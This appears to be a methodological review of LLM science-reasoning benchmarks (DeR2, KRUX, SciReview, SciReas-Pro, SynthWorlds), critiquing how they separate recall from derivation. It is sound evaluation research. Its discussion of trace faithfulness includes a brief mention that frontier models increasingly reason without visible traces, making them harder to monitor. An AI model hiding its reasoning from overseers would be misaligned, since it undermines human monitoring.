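The team could measure the effect of length directly by padding the concept list with neutral text until it is as long as the documents. Du and colleagues improved GPT-4o's scores by up to 4% on a test of long inputs by having the model first write out the relevant information and then solve the problem from this shorter text. A similar condition in DeR2 could have a model write its own list of concepts from the documents and then answer from that list alone. Experts could compare this list with the gold concepts, which would measure extraction far more directly than C − R does.

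### Distractors or just more text

Full-set is longer than Related-only, so the distractor loss also mixes the effects of irrelevant content and length. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) criticizes earlier studies of long inputs for varying both together. When it separated them, statements that competed with the correct one caused most of the loss that grew with length. The tasks involved finding information, so the result may not apply to long derivations, but it supports the idea that DeR2's distractors do more harm than neutral text would. *MUDDLE*'s design could test this, because it compares different types of distractor at the same length and with the relevant material in the same place.

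A few misleading documents may be enough to cause most of the loss in performance. *The First Drop of Ink* (2026) varied the share of a model's documents that were hard distractors, meaning on topic but misleading. Performance dropped sharply with the first few and then leveled off. In one case with 100 distractors, the model's attention to the relevant text fell by 76% when 10% of them were hard. Removing some of the hard distractors afterwards usually helped very little.

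A single distractor makes up about 15% of a DeR2 set of six or seven documents. If DeR2's distractors are equally misleading, Full-set may show most of the possible damage, and adding more distractors would change little. The DeR2 team reports a more gradual, though uneven, decline as the number of distractors rises. But annotators chose how many to include for each question, so questions with many distractors may also differ in other ways.

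Studies disagree about whether distractors lengthen or shorten reasoning. *Reasoning Shift* found that extra text shortened it, while *Lost in the Noise* (2026) found that distractors made models write more and answer less accurately. *Lost in the Noise* sorted five answers to each question by length. Without distractors, longer reasoning went with higher accuracy on some benchmarks and lower accuracy on others, but with distractors that looked relevant, it went with lower accuracy on all of them.

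Both results could be right if a model writes little about obviously irrelevant text but more about text that looks useful. DeR2's distractors are on the same subject as the question, so they are more likely to lengthen the reasoning. *Lost in the Noise* does not show that the extra reasoning causes the errors, because a model may also write more when it is already failing to solve the problem.

### Which conclusions hold up

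The finding that distractors hurt most models' performance is fairly solid. It holds for 13 of the 14 models, several independent studies support it, and the two conditions being compared have the same prompt and tool. The average size of the loss is less certain, because some of it comes from the longer input and from having to choose among more files.

All 14 models also did better with a short list of what they needed than with the papers containing it, so a scientist who can write such a list has good reason to. Missing text, longer input and vague questions probably all widen the 12.5-point gap, so it isn't a measure of extraction failures alone.

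Comparisons between models are more reliable than the absolute sizes of the gaps between conditions, since every model was given the same vague questions and shortened files. These flaws cannot easily explain why distractors lowered Gemini 3 Pro's score by 14.6 points and GPT-5.2's by almost nothing. But the models may have differed in how they used the file tool rather than in how they reasoned, and the later scores make it somewhat uncertain whether Gemini's drop would happen again.

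The Instruction-only score of 56%, achieved without evidence, could reflect recall, derivation, generous grading or a mixture of these. The differences between conditions cannot separate them, so the claim that Instruction-only measures parametric knowledge is not supported. The scores also do not establish that models fail because they cannot switch from memory to evidence.

DeR2 would better test reasoning about new material if the team repeated the filter for every model it tests. The team already has each model's answers when given only the question, so it could start by recalculating each model's gaps on just the questions that model failed. Two runs are too few to identify those questions reliably, but ten would be cheap compared with the 2,500 yuan each question cost to write.

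## What the written reasoning shows about recall and derivation

An evaluator cannot tell from DeR2's four scores whether a model that solved a question unaided recalled the answer or derived it. But models usually write out steps before they answer, so an evaluator can judge these reasoning traces as well as the answers. Nwadike and colleagues argue that evaluators should do this routinely. They want a trace to be valid, meaning that its steps are correct and consistent with the conclusion, and faithful, meaning that it reflects the information the model relied on to reach its answer.

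A valid trace can be unfaithful. A model that has memorized that an eighth of an iodine-131 sample remains after 24 days can still write "three halvings of 8 days each" above its answer, because textbook solutions usually include such a line. A reader would then mistake recall for derivation. A trace can also be faithful but invalid, if it shows a false rule that the model used.

Nwadike and colleagues recommend checking validity mechanically where possible, for example by redoing the arithmetic or running a proof checker. They treat a judge model with a rubric as a fallback that gives weaker evidence. DeR2 uses this fallback because few derivations from theory papers are in a form that a program can check.

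### Matching a trace to the gold concepts

The judge model that grades DeR2's answers also analyzes the traces. It lists every concept, theorem and formula that a trace explicitly uses and compares this list with the gold concepts. It then counts the gold concepts the trace used (TP), the other concepts it used (FP) and the gold concepts it did not use (FN). Two measures follow:

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

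concept recall = TP / (TP + FN)

If a question has five gold concepts and a trace uses three of them plus one other concept, the trace's precision is 0.75 and its concept recall is 0.6. According to the published case notes, Claude Opus 4.1's wrong answer to the attention-layer question used none of the six gold concepts, so its concept recall is 0.

To find out why answers fail, the DeR2 team sampled 50 wrong answers for each model in each condition. The judge model compared each trace with the annotator's solution and assigned it one or two of four labels: missing core concept, misused core concept, faulty reasoning, and numerical or formal slip.

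The judge is given the gold list along with the trace, so it may mistake a vague phrase for a gold concept. The trace may also contain only part of the reasoning. The test prompts ask for an explanation as part of the answer, but several of the tested models do most of their reasoning before they answer, in text that their developers hide or summarize.

### What the trace results show

*Retrieval-Infused Reasoning Sandbox* gives results for Claude Opus 4.1, DeepSeek-V3.1, Doubao 1.6, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1. The table shows their averages, with the number of times the judge applied each label.

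| Condition | Precision | Concept recall | Missing concept | Misused concept | Faulty reasoning | Numerical or formal slip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-only | 0.30 | 0.28 | 39.4 | 2.6 | 38.8 | 3.2 |
| Related-only | 0.30 | 0.28 | 34.0 | 4.0 | 37.0 | 2.8 |
| Full-set | 0.30 | 0.28 | 40.2 | 7.0 | 40.2 | 4.0 |
| Concepts-only | 0.73 | 0.69 | 9.2 | 3.6 | 8.4 | 0.4 |

Two of the Concepts-only averages here differ from the published ones, which do not match the figures for the individual models. The published average precision is 0.766, but no model scored above 0.754.

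The models' concept recall is the same with no documents, with related documents and with the full set, but their average accuracy in these conditions was 55%, 62% and 49%. Doubao 1.6 scored 8.8 points higher with the related documents than with the question alone, while its concept recall fell from 0.267 to 0.247. The two measures should rise together, because the grading rubric also gives credit for using necessary concepts. Either the documents helped in ways that the concept lists do not capture, or the recall measure is too crude to detect the change.

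A concept recall of 0.28 also seems inconsistent with the 55% score for answers given without documents. If every gold concept were necessary and every trace mentioned all the concepts the model used, a fully correct answer would have a concept recall of 1. At most 28% of these answers could then be fully correct, and the 55% score would have to come largely from partial credit. More likely, models often reach the right answer in another way, leave obvious concepts unstated, or recall the result. Concept recall does not distinguish between these explanations, so a correct answer with low concept recall does not prove memorization.

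The jump to 0.69 in Concepts-only is less impressive than it looks, because the model is given the list the judge matches against and can restate it. DeR2 attributes the remaining shortfall to a failure to understand unfamiliar concepts. But some lists include background definitions that a solution may not need to mention, so it isn't reasonable to expect a perfect score.

The error labels have a different problem, which is that there are too few of them in Concepts-only. With one or two labels per answer, 50 wrong answers should produce 50 to 100 labels. Each model has 71 to 96 in the other three conditions, but only 13 to 28 in Concepts-only. Having fewer than 50 wrong answers to sample may explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it. GPT-5.1 has 87 labels in Instruction-only, which must come from at least 44 wrong answers. It lost 40 points in that condition and 19 in Concepts-only,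 so it should have about 20 wrong answers in Concepts-only, but its 13 labels there can cover at most 13. The judge may have left some answers unlabeled, because its instructions call for a label only when the "matching quality is insufficient", and traces that restate the list match it well.

This undermines one of the paper's main conclusions, that supplying the concepts largely eliminates concept errors and leaves mostly procedural ones. Concept errors fall from 42 labels per model in Instruction-only to about 13, but faulty-reasoning labels fall just as steeply. Missing and misused concepts make up 59% of all labels in Concepts-only, compared with between 49% and 52% in the other conditions, so if anything the labels suggest the opposite of the paper's conclusion.

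### An invented rule in Schubert calculus

One of the published failures shows what a reasoning trace can add to a score. The question is from Schubert calculus, a branch of geometry that counts the objects meeting several conditions at once. Here the objects are flags in four-dimensional space, each consisting of a line inside a plane inside a three-dimensional subspace. A permutation (reordering) of the numbers 1 to 4 describes each of the three conditions. The "lifted formulation" adds unknowns to turn these conditions into bilinear equations, which are fairly simple. The question asks how many bilinear equations this takes for the permutations u = 2143, v = 3124 and w₀w = 1423. The last comes from w = 4132 by replacing each number n with 5 − n.

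DeepSeek-V3.1 received the question with its seven gold concepts. It wrote that the number of equations is the total number of descents in the three permutations (a descent is a place where the next number is smaller). It correctly counted two descents in 2143, one in 3124 and one in 1423, and answered 4, but the reference answer is 7.

The DeR2 team does not print a derivation of the 7, but the concept list leads to it with two additions:

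1. According to the list, the last descent in any of u, v and w determines how many positions to consider. Both 2143 and 4132 have a descent at position 3, so the first three positions count.
2. The list mentions coordinates that describe all the flags meeting one of the conditions. If these coordinates already build in the condition for u, only v and w₀w produce equations. The list does not spell this out.
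3. For each position, a certain vector must lie in a smaller subspace. If the permutation has the number n there, this takes n − 1 equations. The list gives the subspaces only in a notation that it does not explain.
4. The first three numbers of v are 3, 1 and 2, which give 2 + 0 + 1 = 3 equations. Those of w₀w are 1, 4 and 2, which give 0 + 3 + 1 = 4. The total is 7.

The trace shows where DeepSeek went wrong. DeepSeek identified the descents correctly and its arithmetic is right, but it made up the rule connecting the descents to the equations. A score of 0 would not distinguish this error from a counting mistake, which would need a different remedy.

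The case notes attribute the failure to a "lack of core concepts" and list three as severely omitted, but all three were in the prompt, so it is more accurate to say that the model did not use them. The label "missing core concept" does not distinguish a model that lacks a fact from one that ignores it, which is the distinction DeR2 was designed to make. The team's diagnosis is partly right in another sense, because the prompt's list of concepts left out details that the model needed, so the case is not a clean example of a model failing to reason from complete information.

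The notes also credit DeepSeek with mentioning the lifted formulation and Schubert varieties, but both terms appear in the question. If the judge model gives similar credit elsewhere, part of the 0.28 may come from traces that repeat terms from the question, which would help explain why the figure is the same with and without documents.

### Testing whether the trace matters

Using a trace to tell recall from derivation assumes that the trace shows how the model reached its answer. A direct test is to change a step and see whether the answer changes. For example, a trace might calculate three half-lives of iodine-131. If a tester replaces "8 days" with "5 days" and lets the model finish, a model that depends on that step should answer 15 days instead of 24. If it still answers 24, it may have ignored the trace, or it may have noticed the error and corrected it.

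Nwadike and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which answers often stayed the same after testers paraphrased, shortened or corrupted the trace. They also cite the reply that some tests count a trace as unfaithful unless it mentions everything that influenced the answer, and that measured faithfulness can be substantially higher under other criteria. A hint that the trace never mentions may still have affected the answer by changing the steps the model wrote. Nwadike and colleagues conclude that evaluators should measure faithfulness rather than assume it or give up on traces. That seems right, and it applies to DeR2, whose team did not test whether the traces were faithful.

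Liu and colleagues, who tested models on altered arithmetic problems, also measured how much of a trace a model needs. They used 250 grade-school problems and a much harder set from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students, each in 11 languages. They had a model write a full trace, kept only the first part of it, from 0% to 100%, and made the model answer immediately.

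Without any of the reasoning trace, the largest model answered about 20% of the grade-school problems correctly in English, French and Chinese. Its accuracy rose steadily as it received more of the trace.

A model might do well on a shortened trace simply because the answer is already in the part it can see. Liu and colleagues therefore calculated a score that discounts such cases:

latent reasoning score = ∫ a(r) · (1 − g(r)) dr, with r running from 0 to 1.

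Here r is the fraction of the trace that remains, a(r) is the model's accuracy, and g(r) is the share of its correct answers for which the remaining text already contains the right number. In English, the largest model scored 0.53 on the grade-school problems and 0.06 on the AIME problems. The AIME score is lower partly because the model was less accurate on those problems, and partly because, when it did solve one from a shortened trace, the remaining text was more likely to contain the answer already.

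If a model is right 20% of the time without a written trace and far more often with one, the trace must help it compute the answer on most problems. Liu and colleagues therefore go too far in concluding that written reasoning mainly brings out an answer the model has already computed. The results do show that on easy problems, some of the trace can contribute nothing to the answer.

Much of a trace may also come after the answer. Nemotron-32B, a model trained with reinforcement learning, often wrote the correct answer in the first fifth of its steps and then kept going. A judge that lists the concepts in such a trace will include some that appeared only after the answer, perhaps while the model was checking its work.

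### Memory or unwritten reasoning

When a model gives a correct answer without written reasoning, it may have recalled the answer or calculated it without writing down the steps. Liu and colleagues tested models on such problems with the numbers and wording changed, and the results suggest that the largest model had not simply memorized most of the answers.

The evidence for unwritten reasoning is still incomplete. After changing a number, Liu and colleagues counted only how often the model repeated the old answer, which was about a third of the time in English. The other two-thirds include both correct new answers and other wrong numbers, and only the correct answers are evidence of calculation. Reporting accuracy on the changed problems would easily separate the two. The results on reworded questions are also inconclusive, because in Opoku and Banahene's experiment most of the benefit of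 memorizing a question carried over to rewordings of it.

Differences between languages further complicate the test. When the smallest model answered in Swahili without writing out its reasoning, it repeated the old answer to 52% of the changed problems and solved only 45% of the reworded ones. Its accuracy on the reworded problems was even lower, at 35%, when it could write out its reasoning. Poor Swahili is therefore probably part of the reason its results look like memorization.

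In theory, traces should matter more on hard problems. Nwadike and colleagues explain that a transformer can do only a limited number of computing steps in a row for each token it produces. Writing down intermediate results lets it build on them, so a problem with a long enough chain of dependent steps requires writing. The drop between the grade-school and AIME problems fits this account. The account also gives some reason to take traces seriously on DeR2's questions, many of which need long derivations.

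But the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. An evaluator who relies on reasoning traces therefore needs to repeat tests like those of Liu and colleagues for each new model, on problems as hard as those in the evaluation. The DeR2 team could start with the open models it tested, because outsiders can cut and edit their traces. Users of the commercial models generally cannot cut or edit the hidden reasoning.

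### Planting errors in research passages

Another approach is to design a task that a model can complete only by working through the steps, so that the result itself is evidence of reasoning. *SciReview*, a benchmark presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, tests whether models can find mistakes in research writing. For each task, a specialist takes a passage written by an expert, inserts a few errors that look plausible in context but have serious scientific consequences, and writes an explanation of each.

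The rules exclude errors that a reader could find by looking up a fact, rewritten definitions that leave the passage consistent, and unsupported claims. In a passage about iodine-131, changing the half-life from 8 days to 9 would be a lookup error. Stating correctly that the half-life is 8 days and then claiming that a sixteenth of the sample remains after 24 days would be closer to what the benchmark wants, because a reader can find the mistake by redoing the calculation. (The real errors are conceptual and much harder to spot.)

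GPT-5.4 found the most planted errors, averaging 62%. *SciReview* reports that when a single false alarm disqualified the whole run, GPT-5.4's score fell to 10%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro still scored 45%. If GPT-5.4 found errors at about the same rate in every run, only about 16% of its runs were free of false alarms. Gemini kept at least 73% of its original score, which was no higher than 62%. No model, including Claude Opus 4.6, found all the errors in more than one passage.

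The benchmark's creators suggest that high scores without the penalty can result from surface pattern-matching. This is a reasonable explanation for GPT-5.4's fall, because a model that flags every sentence that looks slightly off will find many planted errors without deriving anything. But the penalty is severe, since a model that carefully reworks a passage and finds every planted error still gets zero, the same as a model that guesses, if it raises one mistaken objection. A penalized objection could even be correct, if the expert missed a mistake in the original passage. Specialists who read the models' reviews also rated Gemini's the best overall, which gives the stricter ranking some independent support.

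*SciReview* does not depend on faithful traces, but it does not fully rule out recall. A model that has memorized the correct form of a theorem may flag an altered version without deriving it again, even if the passage contains everything needed for the derivation. Comparing the model's explanation of each error with the expert's would expose lucky guesses, but a model can write a convincing explanation for an error it recognized from memory. Passages about results from after the model's knowledge cutoff would make such recognition less likely.

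## Giving the model the facts to see what difficulty remains

A reasoning trace may not show how a model reached its answer, but an evaluator can still extract the facts in it and test whether they help another model. Li, Liu and colleagues do this in *Demystifying Scientific Problem-Solving in LLMs by Probing Knowledge and Reasoning* (2025, presented at ICML 2026), using a method called KRUX (Knowledge & Reasoning Utilization Exams). As in DeR2's Concepts-only condition, a gain from the facts suggests that the model lacked them or failed to recall them. KRUX produces its lists of facts automatically, whereas experts wrote DeR2's.

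The questions come from SciReas, a suite of 15,567 that Li and colleagues selected from ten public science benchmarks. They inspected at least 20 questions from each subtask and kept the subtask only if every question they inspected required both specialist knowledge and several steps of reasoning, which left 75 of 111 subtasks. KRUX uses three of the ten benchmarks: GPQA, MMLU-Pro (a harder successor to MMLU), and LabBench, which covers practical biology such as planning a cloning experiment.

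### From a trace to a list of facts

Li and colleagues call each extracted fact a knowledge ingredient. It is a self-contained sentence that states a fact, definition, mechanism or relationship, applies beyond the question at hand, and contains none of the question's details. The pipeline has four steps:

1. A source model, such as DeepSeek-R1, answers the question and writes out its reasoning.
2. An extractor model reads the trace, without the question, and lists every general fact in it. DeepSeek-R1 usually does this job too.
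3. The tested model receives the list in front of the question.
4. The tested model answers five times with the facts in a different random order, and the scores are averages. The order of the facts therefore cannot give away the order of the steps.

In an example from slides by Li and colleagues, the question is why an AC motor needs a variable voltage when its supply frequency varies. The correct option is that varying the voltage avoids saturation, the point at which the motor's iron core cannot carry much more magnetic flux. One ingredient on the list is that induction motors work best at a constant ratio of voltage to frequency. This fact shows how the voltage should change, but to explain why, the model still has to connect the ratio to the flux in the core.

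### Checks against leaked answers

A list that contains the answer would make the test worthless. Li and colleagues reviewed the lists from 300 traces and report that none revealed any part of the final answer, referred to details of the question, or added anything to the trace.

They also gave models the facts from their own traces, because a material change in the score would suggest that the facts leaked answers or steps. Scores hardly changed. On GPQA, for example, Qwen2.5-7B scored 35.3% without facts and 34.2% with its own. This is a weak check because a model's own trace leads to its own answer. If the facts leaked that answer, the model would repeat it, right or wrong, and its score would stay about the same.

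One of the paper's sample lists comes very close to leaking an answer. The question describes a treatment in which a short synthetic molecule binds to RNA and makes the cell skip a faulty section of a gene. It asks which of four structures plays no part in this, and the answer is R-loops. The list from Qwen's trace includes the statement that using this kind of molecule to induce skipping does not involve R-loops. The DeepSeek-R1 list for the same question is less direct, because it describes R-loops as not directly involved but also describes another option as unrelated, so a model still has to choose between the two.

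### What the facts add

Li and colleagues tested two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They also trained versions of both to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces on about 970,000 mathematics and science problems. The table compares each model's accuracy when given facts from its own trace with its accuracy when given facts from DeepSeek-R1's.

| Model | GPQA, own facts | GPQA, R1's facts | MMLU-Pro, own facts | MMLU-Pro, R1's facts | LabBench, own facts | LabBench, R1's facts |
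|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 34.2% | 47.2% | 59.0% | 68.9% | 30.9% | 41.4% |
| Qwen, trained on reasoning | 40.8% | 54.5% | 65.7% | 71.6% | 33.8% | 43.9% |
| Llama | 29.1% | 43.6% | 47.7% | 60.5% | 34.4% | 42.3% |
| Llama, trained on reasoning | 39.4% | 54.7% | 63.8% | 72.7% | 36.6% | 48.7% |

The first experiment compares facts with training. On GPQA, Qwen rises from 35.3% with no facts to 47.2% with DeepSeek-R1's, which puts it above the version trained on reasoning, at 40.8%. (The paper gives 40.8% both as this version's score without facts and as its score with its own facts. Another table has 40.6% without facts, so the confusion hardly matters.)

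Li and colleagues conclude that a model given good facts but no reasoning training outperforms its reasoning-trained counterparts by at least 10%. That is a relative figure, equivalent to a lead of 4 to 6 points over the best trained version on GPQA and LabBench. The lead mostly disappears on MMLU-Pro, where Qwen with DeepSeek-R1's facts is only 1.9 points ahead of its best trained version, and Llama with those facts is 3.3 points behind its own.

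In the second experiment, the trained models were also given DeepSeek-R1's facts. They improved about as much as the untrained ones on GPQA, where the trained Qwen reached 54.5%, so models trained for reasoning evidently still needed the facts. Even with the best combination, both models got about 45% of the GPQA questions wrong. Some of those errors must come from using the facts poorly, and others from incomplete or incorrect lists of facts, since DeepSeek-R1 does not solve every question itself.

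### Facts the model already knew

Li and colleagues acknowledge that DeepSeek-R1's facts could have helped in two ways. The facts may have been new to the smaller model, or the model may have stored them but failed to recall them when it needed them. In the third experiment, the researchers try to separate these explanations by using versions of Qwen and Llama trained only on mathematics, which should add few facts about biology or chemistry.

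Li and colleagues extracted the facts from the mathematics-trained models' traces on science questions and used a language model to turn each fact into a multiple-choice question with four to six wrong options. On facts from the GPQA traces, the original Qwen answered 72.3% correctly and the mathematics-trained version 73.0%. For Llama the figures were 70.9% and 68.9%, and on MMLU-Pro the two versions of each model were within a point of each other. The original models' knowledge of the facts was therefore about as good as that of the mathematics-trained versions.

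The mathematics-trained versions wrote down more useful facts. The original Qwen scored 59.0% on MMLU-Pro when given facts from its own traces and 63.7% when given facts from its mathematics-trained version. Li and colleagues conclude that recalling stored knowledge is itself a bottleneck, and that training for reasoning works partly by improving recall.

The multiple-choice questions suit this purpose because they test whether a model has stored a fact, not whether it produces the fact unprompted. But Li and colleagues used them only to test Qwen on the mathematics-trained models' facts, which raised its MMLU-Pro score by 4.6 points. DeepSeek-R1's facts raised the score by 9.8 points, and it is unclear how many of them Qwen had already stored. Researchers could test Qwen on these facts too, then recalculate the gain on questions where it had stored every listed fact. This would show how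 much of the larger gain comes from better recall.

A useful "fact" may also be the product of reasoning. Suppose a model works out that an eighth of a radioactive sample remains after three half-lives and states this as a general rule. The extractor would list the rule as a fact. A weaker model might mark the rule as true in a multiple-choice question but fail to use it when solving the problem. Its weakness would then be in deciding what is relevant to the problem, which is arguably part of reasoning.

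The scores in the table allow another test of the conclusion. If training on reasoning mainly improved recall, most of its benefit should disappear once both versions of a model have the same good facts. On GPQA, training raises Qwen's score by 6.6 points with its own facts and by 7.3 points with DeepSeek-R1's. On MMLU-Pro, the gain falls from 6.7 points to 2.8. Llama's gain also rises slightly on GPQA (10.4 to 11.2) and falls on MMLU-Pro (16.1 to 12.2). Better recall may therefore explain part of the benefit on MMLU-Pro, but there is no sign of that in the GPQA scores. The comparison is imperfect because a trained model may also recall facts that are missing from DeepSeek-R1's list.

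### How much the list gives away

A list of facts can reveal how to solve a problem even if it leaves out the answer. The paper gives an example extracted from a trace about doubling a quantity and converting it from cups to gallons. The list includes the facts that a gallon is 16 cups, that doubling means multiplying by two, and that converting to a larger unit means dividing. Each fact is true in general, but together they form a plan for solving the problem. A scientist with a new problem has no such list, because knowing which facts matter usually comes from having solved it. Li and colleagues themselves describe the first experiment's result as an upper bound.

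To test whether such hints cause the gains, they mixed each MMLU-Pro question's facts with facts from five other questions in the same subject. They argue that if the lists mainly encode the steps of a particular solution, the extra facts should greatly reduce the gain. With the mixed list, Qwen still scored 5.9 points higher than with its own facts, compared with 9.8 points higher with the unmixed list. Llama's gain fell from 12.8 points to 10.4, and the average gain across all eight models, including the trained versions, fell from 8.5 to 5.6.

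This control does not answer the objection, because the prompt still contains the original facts and any hints in them. It shows that models can pick useful facts out of a longer list, though with about a third less benefit. Li and colleagues could instead have replaced the original facts with facts from related questions. Better still, they could have asked a specialist who had seen only the question's topic to choose the facts. If most of the gain remained, that would be much better evidence that the models lacked general knowledge and not a solution path.

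The wording of the list also matters. Facts extracted by DeepSeek-R1 raised Qwen's GPQA score by 13.0 points. When other models extracted facts from the same traces, the gain was 11.7 points with Gemini 3 Flash and 8.5 with a smaller Qwen3 model. All three results support the claim that the facts help, but the variation between them makes the size of the effect less certain.

All the questions are public, so DeepSeek-R1 may have remembered some answers and written its traces to fit them, in which case the facts in those traces would point toward the answers. A tester could avoid this by using KRUX on questions newer than DeepSeek-R1's knowledge cutoff, but DeepSeek-R1 would solve fewer of them and supply worse facts.

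### Evidence from larger models

Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B are far smaller than the models a scientist would now use, and larger models store more facts. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) studies whether recall is still a problem in 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, using ten questions about each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia.

They count a fact as stored if a model can supply it when shown the text that leads up to it in the original article. They count it as known only if the model correctly answers four differently worded questions about it, two of which ask for the fact in reverse. For example, a model that can name the club where a band first played must also be able to name the band that first played there. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 models had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but the leading models failed to recall 25% to 33% of them when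 they answered without thinking first. Letting models think first recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall without thinking.

The standard for knowing a fact is strict, since a model fails if it answers even one of the four questions badly. Wikipedia is likely to be unusually well covered in training data, so the storage figures may be lower for specialist science. But the study supports Li and colleagues' general claim that models store facts they cannot readily recall, and it tested much stronger models than they did.

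Thinking can help a model recall facts even when a question requires no derivation. In *Thinking to Recall* (2026), Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B on short factual questions, with thinking switched on and off. Thinking helped all three models, and it did not clearly help more on questions labeled as complex than on simple ones.

Gekhman and colleagues then extracted the facts that Gemini 2.5 Flash had written while thinking. They removed statements that linked either the correct answer or the model's own answer to the question, a stricter precaution than KRUX takes. With the remaining facts in the prompt and thinking switched off, the model recovered most of the benefit of thinking, measured by how often at least one of several attempts was right. In KRUX, a model's own facts made almost no difference, probably because the model still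 wrote out its reasoning and could recall them again.

Some of the benefit did not depend on facts. When Gekhman and colleagues replaced the trace with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, accuracy on one set of questions was 26.2%, compared with 20.6% without thinking. The model seems to have used the extra text to do more computation. KRUX partly controls for this by comparing DeepSeek-R1's facts with the model's own, which also add text to the prompt.

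*Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) finds that reasoning models do not, by default, reason as well as they could when they need to remember a fact, and that reinforcement learning on trivia-style questions can improve both this reasoning and their recall. This makes it more plausible that reasoning training improved recall in KRUX, but the mathematics training there had a different aim.

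### Questions that more thinking solves

Li and colleagues also looked for questions where facts are not the main obstacle. Some questions in SciReas take little work once a model recalls the right fact. To remove these, they ran two OpenAI reasoning models, o3-mini and o4-mini, at low and high reasoning effort, a setting that limits how much a model writes before it answers. According to the paper, SciReas-Pro consists of the 1,260 questions that at least one of the models got wrong at low effort and right at high effort.

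A model has the same weights at both effort settings, so Li and colleagues assume that it had the knowledge both times and needed more reasoning. To check this, they showed GPT-4.1 each failed answer next to a successful one and asked whether the failure came from reasoning or from missing knowledge. GPT-4.1 attributed 91% of the failures to reasoning. Li and colleagues also labeled 80 cases themselves and report a figure of 90%, which suggests that about nine in ten low-effort failures were failures of reasoning. It is unclear from their wording whether 90% is the share they attributed to reasoning or how often they agreed with GPT-4.1. If it is the agreement rate, the share they attributed to reasoning could be from about 81% to 100%.

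This check can mistake a failure of recall for a failure of reasoning. If thinking helps a model recall a fact, a question can move from wrong to right because the model remembered that fact. The wrong answer may still look like hasty reasoning, especially next to the correct one. KRUX itself suggests that reasoning improves recall, so Li and colleagues cannot treat a benefit from extra thinking as purely a benefit to reasoning. Matched problems that keep the reasoning and change the subject, like those in *IsoSci* by Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026), do not depend on the assumption that extra thinking helps only reasoning.

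SciReas-Pro is also mostly a test of calculation. A simple rule that looks for numbers classifies 1,172 of its questions (93%) as involving mathematics. Of the other 88, the original Qwen solved 11, the mathematics-trained version solved 12, and a version trained on science problems solved 21. If mathematics training substantially improved recall of science facts, it should have helped more on these questions, though 88 questions is a small sample.

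### Chance successes in the selection

A model can also fail at low effort and succeed at high effort by luck. Li and colleagues ran o3-mini and o4-mini at a setting that makes their answers vary from one run to the next. Suppose a model has the same probability p of solving a question at either effort level, so that extra thinking does not help. The probability that it fails the first time and succeeds the second is

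p(1 − p).

This is 25% when p = 0.5. With two models, each with its own chance of selecting the question, the probability of selection becomes

1 − [1 − p(1 − p)]²,

or about 44%. Even pure guessing on a four-option question (p = 0.25) would get the question selected 34% of the time. Questions on which luck matters most are therefore much more likely to enter than those a model always solves or always fails.

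Results on SciEval, one of the ten benchmarks, suggest that this happened. With higher effort, o3-mini's score fell from 83.8% to 83.4% and o4-mini's rose from 87.1% to 87.5%. SciReas-Pro still includes 21 SciEval questions. Extra thinking may have helped with some of them while hurting on others, but chance is the simpler explanation for many.

The published counts also do not fit the stated rule. On SciBench, a set of 692 college-level problems, o3-mini's score rose from 46.0% to 66.3%, so that model alone must have gone from wrong to right on at least 140 problems. SciReas-Pro contains only 40 problems from SciBench. Li and colleagues may have applied another filter, or kept only questions on which both models improved. Requiring both to improve would cut the probability of selecting a question by chance at p = 0.5 from 44% to about 6%, so the amount of noise in SciReas-Pro depends on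 which rule they used.

Li and colleagues report that o3-mini and o4-mini agreed 94.3% of the time on which SciEval questions needed high effort. If this figure includes the questions that neither model selected, it means little, because two models that each selected 3% of the questions at random would agree about 94% of the time.

Chance cannot easily explain the whole effect, because the gap between low and high effort also widens on SciReas-Pro for models that weren't used to choose its questions. GPT-5's gap grows from 3.0 points on SciReas to 12.2 on SciReas-Pro, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's grows only from 0.35 to 2.3. Dropping questions that every model solves or fails would widen the gap somewhat, but a fourfold increase for GPT-5 suggests that longer thinking helps on many of the chosen questions. The scores of o3-mini and o4-mini on SciReas-Pro are less informative, because their failures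 and successes determined which questions it includes.

Li and colleagues repeated the selection with a different Qwen model, keeping questions that it solved with thinking on but failed with thinking off. The resulting 3,208 questions also widen the gaps between low and high effort for several models, so the approach does not depend on OpenAI's models. But if each setting were run only once, some questions would again be selected by chance.

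Repeated runs would be a better safeguard. A tester could keep only questions that a model fails in, say, all five runs at low effort and solves in at least four of five at high effort. A question that the model has a 50% chance of solving at either effort level would pass about 0.6% of the time. The slides by Li and colleagues describe a similar precaution for KRUX, which is to collect questions that a model solves with the facts, exclude those it gets right by chance, and test again with the facts in a new order.

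## Same reasoning, different facts: renamed worlds and matched problems

KRUX keeps the question the same and varies the facts that come with it. A tester can also keep the solution steps and change the facts in the question itself, like the invented isotope's half-life of 5 days. A model that does much worse with the new facts was probably relying on its memory of the old ones. This holds only if the new version is no harder in other ways, and ensuring that is the main difficulty.

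### One set of facts, two sets of names

SynthWorlds, by Gu and colleagues, consists of two collections of documents that contain the same facts under different names. The facts come from Wikidata, a public database that records, for example, that the actor Ryan Reynolds was born in Vancouver. Software builds the collections in four steps:

1. It picks a well-connected part of the database, with about 161,000 facts.
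2. A language model invents a new name for everything that has a proper name, such as a person, city or university. The new names fit the kind of thing they describe, and related names change together. Vancouver becomes Metronis, so George Vancouver, the city's namesake, becomes Altheon Metronis. The software also shifts every date by the same amount.
3. A language model writes a document about each thing under its invented name. It has no stored knowledge of Metronis, so it is unlikely to add anything from memory.
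4. A language model puts the real names back to make the second collection.

Each collection has 6,290 documents. Gu and colleagues told a language model that the names had changed, asked it to identify the real subject of each invented document, and removed every document whose subject it identified correctly.

The questions also come in matching versions. One asks who Ryan Reynolds's birth city was named after, and its counterpart asks the same about Derek Veylan, the actor's invented double. Both require finding the city and then who it was named after, but a model may be able to recall the first answer from its training data.

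The knowledge advantage gap is the difference between the two scores:

gap = score with real names − score with invented names.

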